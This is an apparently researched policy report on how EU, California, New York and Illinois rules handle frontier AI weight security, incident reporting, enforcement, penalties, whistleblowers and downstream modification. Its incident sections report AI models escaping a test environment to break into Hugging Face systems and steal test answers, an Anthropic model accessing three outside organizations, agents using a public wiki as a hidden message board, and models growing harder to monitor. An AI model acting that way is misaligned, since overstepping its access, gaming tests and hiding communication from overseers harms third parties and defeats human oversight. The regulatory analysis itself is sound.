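Neither the Code nor the state laws set a numerical security level. Researchers and companies often use RAND's scale, which the Code also suggests as a reference for model reports. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
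|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defense |
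| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the system; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND built the scale from interviews with around 30 experts, who helped estimate which attackers could carry out each kind of attack. The scale places each defense at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it prevents. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes the levels as guidance rather than a compliance standard.

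The Code's minimum goal roughly matches SL3, the first level designed to stop insiders and organized criminals. The *International AI Safety Report* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from these two groups, while others had made no public security commitments.

AI companies' security seems to be at or below that level. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put every company below SL3 in July 2025. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026)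 summarizes the same story as placing them below it.

A company whose security is just below SL3 could be missing the minimum goal in the EU's Code. It has not necessarily broken its commitment, since it may lack a measure on RAND's list but have a good substitute. The AI Office would have grounds to ask whether it does, but outsiders can't settle the question because developers send the details of their security to the Office in confidence.

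Some labs appear to have lacked basic protections until recently. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that labs sometimes still store weights on researchers' laptops, but expects this to become less common. The speaker names no company. Any lab that still keeps weights on laptops would fall short of RAND's benchmark even for SL2.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centers. It cites US government standards for facilities that handle classified intelligence.

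### Developers that publish their weights

The Code's security commitment ends when the signatory publishes the weights for anyone to download or securely deletes them, because there is then nothing left to steal. SB 53 likewise covers only unreleased weights. Until publication, a developer that plans to release its weights must protect them like any others, because it may still find a danger in testing and decide to keep the model private.

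A company can avoid the duty to protect its weights by publishing them, but in the EU it must first conclude that the risks of release are acceptable, taking into account how easily users could remove the safeguards. A signatory that considers the theft of its model too dangerous would struggle to justify publishing it. California lets developers make that judgment under their own frameworks.

The Code also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. As open models improve, more closed models will qualify for the exemption.

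But the Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. Suppose an open model is better at almost everything, but its developer removed dangerous biology from the training data. A closed model that is weaker overall might still be much better at helping someone make a pathogen, and a thief would want it for that reason. The Code says its provisions should be read in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, so the exemption should not apply here. The AI Office could avoid disputes by confirming this.

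### Can a small company defend itself?

Security may be the hardest duty to scale down. A small developer can write a shorter report because it has fewer models and less to describe. But a spy agency can use the same tools to steal weights from a 40-person company as from Google. RAND points out that states reuse these tools, so another attack costs them little once they have paid for development. Even a small company needs someone to respond to alerts at any hour.

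Small companies also have some advantages. Attackers choose targets partly by value, so a company whose model is well behind the frontier is less tempting. Using a modern cloud provider also gives a company some protection, although RAND makes this point about SL1, which it warns stops only the most trivial attacks. Small companies have fewer insiders too, and some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. A company of 40 people is already close to that number, whereas a large lab would have to take access away from many of its researchers or give them a more restricted way to work.

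There is little direct evidence on how well smaller developers protect their weights. The *Financial Times* report covers two of the world's richest labs, and the *International AI Safety Report* says only that security varies across the industry. If OpenAI and Anthropic are barely at SL3, few smaller companies are likely to be above it. But this is an inference from their resources, and a small company that gives few people access to its weights might do better.

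The EU and the states respond to this problem in opposite ways. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies shorten their model reports but holds them to the same security commitment as larger companies, though any company may substitute equivalent measures. The state laws set no weight-security requirements for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. The EU's approach fits the risk better, since a stolen model is just as dangerous whoever trained it, but it may demand more than a small company can deliver.

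Above SL3, a developer's size matters less, because even the largest developers probably cannot keep out a determined state without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts that companies will need support from intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of the scale. Governments could offer that support to any developer, whatever its revenue, if its model is dangerous enough.

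## What must be reported to governments, and how fast?

To supervise developers or help them keep out spies, a government must know which developers the rules cover and when something goes wrong. Most of these jurisdictions therefore require developers to notify or register with regulators, and all of them require developers to report serious incidents. The US states also require large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

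### Telling regulators that a developer is covered

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission about each model within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold. The hypothetical 87-day run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would pass the threshold after about 15 days, but its developer would know this before training began. The AI Office could therefore learn about a model months before its release.

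The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. In exceptional cases, the provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. For example, a company might show that an inefficient training run produced a model far weaker than others trained with the same compute. The provider must substantiate the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

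New York and Illinois register companies instead of models. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. The company must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

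New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) says the office in charge is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services.

Illinois has almost the same rule with the same starting date, but it requires developers to renew their statements every year. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The ownership rules are stricter for private companies, which must name everyone who holds at least 5% or held that much in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and many have no such owner.

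Neither statute requires the statement to include a model's training compute or capabilities, although both let the state ask for more information. California doesn't require registration. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents but don't have to register in any of the three states, so New York could first learn that such a developer exists from a report that its model has hurt someone.

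### Summaries of internal risks

A developer's most capable model is often available only to its own staff, so California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of what they have concluded about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and only has to communicate in writing. In New York, DIGIT must agree to the schedule, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). Illinois also requires its agency's agreement.

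These summaries cover the assessments a developer has made, but the laws don't specify how often it must make them. The developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages internal risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If the developer commits in its framework to a new assessment whenever its staff start using a stronger model, the state should receive a useful series of summaries. If it commits to only one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries may contain nothing new.

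Timing is also a weakness. A lab could start using a powerful model the day after sending a summary, and the state might not hear about it for three months. An incident report would arrive sooner, but only if something had gone wrong in a way that met the legal definition.

The summaries are confidential. California must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether the summaries contain anything useful.

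### What counts as an incident?

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
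- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

The EU's Code uses a broader list and sets a different deadline for each kind of harm.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
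| What counts | The four events above | Same | Same | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Same | Same | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
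| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Infrastructure, 2 days; cybersecurity, 5 days; death, 10 days; other harm, 15 days |
| When the clock starts | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Developer learns that its model was involved |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |

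The text of Illinois's SB 315 sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the Illinois Senate Democrats gave the same figure when they announced that the governor had signed the law. But Chip Dispatch describes New York's deadline, also 72 hours, as the shortest of the three states.

The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already fit one of the four descriptions. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and starts interfering with a hospital's equipment, but nobody has been hurt yet. Unless the model deceived its developer along the way, this is probably not a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule would not apply. These AI laws might not require the developer to call the hospital and the police, though it would have strong moral reasons to do so.

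A state report can be short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and, in all three states, whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Under the Code, a signatory must provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Both must explain the causes and what the company has done about them. New York could require more follow-up without new legislation, because DIGIT may require further information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

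The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, therefore has no fixed deadline, but it also cannot be sure that reporting within 15 days is quick enough.

Most of what the states receive will stay secret. Each state must publish a yearly summary of incidents, with the details anonymized and combined, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Anonymity may be hard to maintain because the laws cover so few companies. If California received only one report in a year, readers could probably match it to a news story.

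### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

The July 2026 intrusion, in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment to steal a test's answers, is a good case for trying out these definitions. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models reached Hugging Face's working systems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Neither account mentions deaths or injuries.

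California had the only state law in force at the time. At least one of the models had probably passed 10^26 operations, since Stan describes one as a flagship. Assuming it had, the four parts of the definition apply as follows.

**Weights.** The models attacked another company's systems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied or altered OpenAI's weights, and in any case nobody was hurt.

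The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which is the kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk covers. However, the known harm fell far short of the casualties or property damage that the definition requires.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of the models, but this part of the definition also requires death or bodily injury.

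The deception provision is the only one that might have required a report. An autonomous attack on a real company is good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its hacking test was designed to elicit this behavior, but that seems weak, because a test of whether a model can break into a practice target isn't designed to make it deceive its developer. A better argument is that the behavior wasn't "deceptive" in the law's sense. A model that escapes through a security gap hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. Using stolen answers to pass a test is deceptive, but the law covers deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, and cheating for a higher score may not qualify.

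Based on the public facts, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Its internal records might change that, for example if they showed that the models hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors. California's lawsuit may not settle the question, since the complaint's title page cites other laws.

The result would be the same in New York and Illinois under their current definitions. Those states would require a report sooner than California only if the event counted as an incident.

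EU rules come much closer to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days, even if nobody is injured. The duty covers a model's whole life, including testing. There is some room to argue about whether the duty applies, because Hugging Face is an American company, and about how it applies to any model that OpenAI had not yet released in Europe. A company that had not signed the Code could also argue that the damage was not serious enough to report, because the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident mentions harm to property but not cybersecurity breaches as such.

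### What the Commission asked in November

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained in July that Europe had responded to the intrusion with silence. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices.

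If companies had reported every serious breach within five days, the Commission should already have had a rough count. Its questions don't prove that reports were missing, since some incidents may not have been serious enough to report, and the Commission may have wanted to compare the reports it had with the companies' own totals. But a regulator that relies on companies to report their own failures needs some way to check for unreported ones. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it.

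The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. No incident rule would have required a company to report this, because the change is gradual rather than a single event. The information would fit better in the EU's model reports or the states' summaries of internal risk. In California, a company that found its models harder to monitor would have to mention this only if the finding was part of a risk assessment and was included in the summary.

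### Narrow and broad definitions

New York's legislators first chose a much broader definition. Under the version the governor signed in December 2025, a "safety incident" was one that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's guide, *From Transparency to Oversight*. Nobody had to have been hurt. The National Law Review lists events that could qualify, including theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls and unauthorized use of a frontier model. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly have counted as a critical failure of controls. The 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's.

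The narrow definition is easier to apply. A company can usually tell whether someone has been injured, but it must use judgment to decide whether an event is evidence of increased risk, and it may judge in its own favor. Limiting reports to a short list of grave events also keeps a small government office from receiving more than it can assess. If each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California's attorney general had required a report within 72 hours, officials could have spent months on one company's tests, and many of the events may have been trivial.

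But the narrow definition fits the laws' stated purpose poorly. According to SB 53's findings, legislators wanted incident reports to help the state respond if dangerous capabilities emerge (AGORA). A model that breaks into a real company's servers has demonstrated such a capability, even if no one is injured. Under the current definition, the state might not receive a report until a similar model had attacked a hospital.

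The states could require developers to report serious near misses promptly, meaning any loss of control that reached someone else's systems, and to list the rest in their quarterly summaries of internal risks. Officials could then see whether near misses were increasing without processing 80 separate reports. New York may be able to do this by regulation, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. California's Legislature would probably have to amend SB 53.

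### Reporting before the facts are known

A short deadline forces a company to report an incident to the government while its engineers are still working out what happened. The company may blame the wrong model, and the people who understand the incident best may have to stop containing it to answer lawyers' questions. There is little direct evidence of how much this burdens AI developers, partly because the 72-hour rules have not yet taken effect.

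The closest parallel is the same New York department's proposal to change its cybersecurity rules for financial companies. The Chamber (2023), a business group, predicted that the notification triggers would lead to overreporting and suggested requiring reports only of material events. But the Chamber was an interested party making a forecast about a different industry, and the AI laws already set a much higher bar for reporting than the one it requested. New York's current definition is so narrow that underreporting seems the greater danger.

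The date a reporting period starts can matter as much as its length. Suppose that on March 3 a developer has good reason to believe that its model escaped control and seriously injured a factory worker, and that its investigators confirm this on March 20. New York and Illinois would require a report by March 6. The EU deadline for serious harm to health would be March 18 if the developer knew on March 3 that its model was involved. California's deadline would also be March 18 if the developer "discovered" the incident on March 3. But the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when investigators confirmed it, which would move the deadline to April 4. A longer investigation could delay the report further.

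The first report is fairly easy to file quickly, because a company can describe what it knows in a few sentences and correct mistakes later. Recognizing an incident in time is harder, especially when a customer notices it first. Kilpatrick expects developers to write notification duties into their contracts with customers, and suggests that companies may design their procedures around New York's deadline.

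From January, a developer whose model operates in both New York and California will have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours, but will have another 12 days to give the same information to California's emergency office. California's longer deadline may therefore save these developers little work.

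## What happens to a developer that does not comply?

A developer that misses a reporting deadline or breaks another of these duties can be fined in the EU or the states. The EU can also order it to take a model off the market, which California cannot do under SB 53. There are few enforcement cases so far. The EU has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2, 2026, and New York and Illinois cannot penalize anyone under their new laws until January 1, 2027.

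### From questions to a recall

The AI Office's powers become more severe in steps, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and model reports.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the documents are insufficient or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The developer must give the testers access, which can include source code.
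3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company can also be fined before anyone has shown that its model is unsafe. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Article 101 allows fines for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, and for refusing access to a model. These fines matter because the regulator depends on the company for most of its evidence.

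Before ordering a measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a company might promise to disconnect its test computers from the internet. The Commission could prove a breach of that promise much more easily than a failure to "mitigate" a risk.

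The AI Office prefers to talk with developers before using any of these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue is quick, but outsiders cannot see what a company has promised or whether the Office pressed it hard. Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

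A small staff is another reason to prefer dialogue. In late July, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may overlap. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

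If all 36 staff did nothing else, they could run about 14 reviews at once on the scale of METR's two-and-a-half-person review of Anthropic. That might be enough, since perhaps 5 to 15 companies have the heaviest duties, but the staff also have to read model reports and follow up on incidents. They get some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which, according to Cornelißen, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10 and was testing both.

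### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed to Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but she did not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

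The safety questions asked:

- how developers stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying.

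Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, thinks the requests show that the Office expects companies to have spent the year before enforcement preparing. In his reading, they should already have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, written their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. He reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

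Virkkunen said the Office had not sent requests to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies outside those informal talks. A developer can therefore often avoid a formal request by answering an informal one. Signing the Code also helps. According to Christoph, companies that have not signed should expect more requests under the Commission's guidelines.

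This approach saves the Office work, but the companies with the most capable models can face less formal scrutiny because they talk to the Office most. By October, informal contact with two of them was no longer enough.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing exemption

In the same summer as OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, also during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office sent a second round of requests in November. On November 25, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that both companies had answered both rounds, but would not disclose the number of incidents (黃, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, 2026).

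On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly in December or January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, it had neither found a violation nor imposed a fine on either company.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not police the tests themselves, but argued that the Act applies once a model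 escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers.

The official's argument is somewhat persuasive, because a test that attacks someone else's servers is no longer confined to the laboratory. But it would make a developer's legal duties depend on how the test turned out. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment instead. That approach seems stronger if the model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in the EU, because the developer then had a duty to assess and reduce its risks anyway.

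A late incident report might be easier to prove. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If the episode was a serious incident and they also waited weeks to tell the AI Office, the company may have breached its duty to report "without undue delay".

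That month, Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The open letter that Uuk describes also urges the EU to be ready to take every step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose one. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission had more staff for those cases than the AI Office has now.

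### Who can be fined in the states?

Section 22757.15 of SB 53, as archived by AGORA, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe the violation is. It applies when a developer:

- fails to publish or send a required document that meets the law's standards;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- fails to report an incident;
- does not follow its own safety framework.

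Only the attorney general, and not the Office of Emergency Services, can sue for the penalty.

The civil penalty section of SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers, and the law sets no civil penalty for smaller ones that neglect their shorter list of duties. If a start-up with $400 million in revenue lost control of a model, someone died and the company told nobody, it would have broken the law, but the state could not fine it under this section.

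The start-up might still be punished. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, and California's unfair-competition law prohibits unlawful business practices. The attorney general might use that law, as he has against OpenAI, but he would have to persuade a court that a breach of SB 53 counts as an unlawful practice. The families of people killed could also sue under ordinary liability law. Still, if legislators wanted small developers to report deadly incidents, it is hard to see why they set no penalty for failing to do so.

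SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a company skips a promised test on three models, the attorney general could argue for three violations and $3 million in penalties, while the company would argue that it committed only one violation.

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois adds a daily charge to its fines, which gives a company a reason to correct a violation quickly.

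### How much would a fine hurt?

The table compares the maximum penalties for companies of different sizes, using dollars for California and euros for the EU.

| Annual revenue | California, per violation | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | No civil penalty under SB 53 | 15 million (30% of revenue) |
| Just over 500 million | 1 million (0.2%) | 15 million (3%) |
| 10 billion | 1 million (0.01%) | 300 million (3%) |

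A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Suppose its framework requires another week of testing before it releases a model that would earn $5 million a day. Skipping the testing would bring in $35 million sooner, at the risk of a $1 million penalty. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation is 0.03% of this company's annual revenue.

The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter the largest developers. If a court found that a company broke its own safety rules, the company could lose far more than the fine, for instance because customers leave or because the ruling helps people who sue it for harm. That gives companies a reason to comply, but the effect depends on how much publicity the case gets and is hard to predict.

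In the EU, the maximum fine is large enough to matter to any company, but it can take a larger share of a small company's turnover. The maximum is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million, so its share of turnover grows as companies get smaller. A start-up with a turnover of €15 million could in theory be fined a full year's turnover.

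The AI Act as passed in 2024 caps many other fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. That relief applies only to fines under Article 99. Article 101 has no equivalent, although it requires the Commission to consider proportionality when it sets a fine. A small developer would probably pay much less than the maximum, but that depends on the Commission's judgment.

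For a large company, losing access to the EU market could be worse than any fine. If a company with €10 billion in turnover earned a fifth of that from one model in the EU, an order to withdraw the model for a year would cost it €2 billion, almost seven times the maximum fine. The order would also take the model away from every European business that relied on it, so the Commission has good reason to keep such orders for extreme cases.

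### How do breaches come to light?

Much of what these laws regulate happens inside the company, so regulators often need an insider to report violations. SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns. If a small developer dismisses such an employee for reporting concerns, the employee can sue, even if the state cannot fine the developer under SB 53.

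The protection covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues with power to investigate. If the company punishes an employee, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

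Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it.

The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A data center engineer who notices that a safety test never took place would probably not qualify.

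"Illusion" is too strong, though, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. The gap is mainly in reports of dangers that break no rule. If the engineer learned that a model was dangerous but its release complied with a weak framework, neither law would clearly protect the engineer for reporting it. SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR.

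In the EU, the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a general complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model). The Act entitles downstream providers to technical information about the model, so they can readily tell when that information is missing or wrong. But they rarely see a developer's safety tests or security, and a company whose product depends on a single model may hesitate to report its supplier.

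## Who is responsible when another company modifies the model?

Companies often modify a model before building on it. Suppose one company trains a general model, a second trains it further on medical texts, and a third builds the result into an app for doctors. Under the AI Act, the first company is the model's provider and the third is a downstream provider. Lawyers call the second a downstream modifier. If the app gives dangerous advice, any of the three may have caused it.

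If the law gives every company in the chain the full set of duties, they may all pay for the same tests. If it gives duties only to the original developer, those duties can lapse once someone else changes the model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, imagine an organization that trains a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the Act bound only original providers, the organization would not have to assess the new risks. Neither would the original provider, since it did not make the change and might not know about it.

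### One third of the original compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Act itself does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has since repeated the rule unchanged in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ.

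The Commission chose a proportion of the original training compute because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is usually estimated by multiplying the number of parameters by the amount of data, so a modifier who retrains all the parameters with a third of the original compute uses about a third as much data as the original developer did.

This threshold is much higher than the one the AI Office first proposed. The draft set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP for anyone modifying an ordinary general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens would have used 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP and crossed it. Under the final rule, if the original developer had used 15 trillion tokens, the company could use up to 5 trillion without crossing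 the threshold.

If a modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The table shows how both rules apply to two companies that modify a model originally trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Compute for the modification | Share of the original | Provider if the original compute is known? | Provider under the fallback? |
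|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 27% | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The first company's status depends on whether it can find out the original model's training compute, which developers seldom publish. Estimates don't fully solve the problem, because the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. If the original figure is between 2.1 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25, the threshold for modifications is between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, and the compute each company used falls within that range.

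### What a new provider owes

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only its own changes. It must document the modification, summarize the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies.

The second company in the table has many more duties because the original was a systemic-risk model, and the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The company therefore owes the full set of systemic-risk duties, from notifying the Commission to reporting serious incidents. The guidelines do not expressly limit these duties to the modification. That is reasonable for safety testing, because nobody can test the added training separately from the model it changed, but a company using 34% of the original compute may owe all of these duties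 while one using 33% owes none.

Companies could stay under the one-third threshold by modifying a model in stages. If one company adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the table and another then adds the same amount, neither exceeds the threshold, though together they have used 53% of the original compute. The guidelines do not address this case or repeated modifications by one company. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total of the compute they use, in case the Commission counts successive modifications together.

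The rule also fits awkwardly with the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model would have counted as posing systemic risk if the first developer had done all the training. But the second company used only 22% of the original compute, so on the numbers alone it isn't a provider, and the original developer never passed the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant.

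A company that modifies a model might also have to comply before the original developer does. The original developer has until August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025, including its own later versions, which the Commission treats as the same model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly changes such a model doesn't get this extra time.

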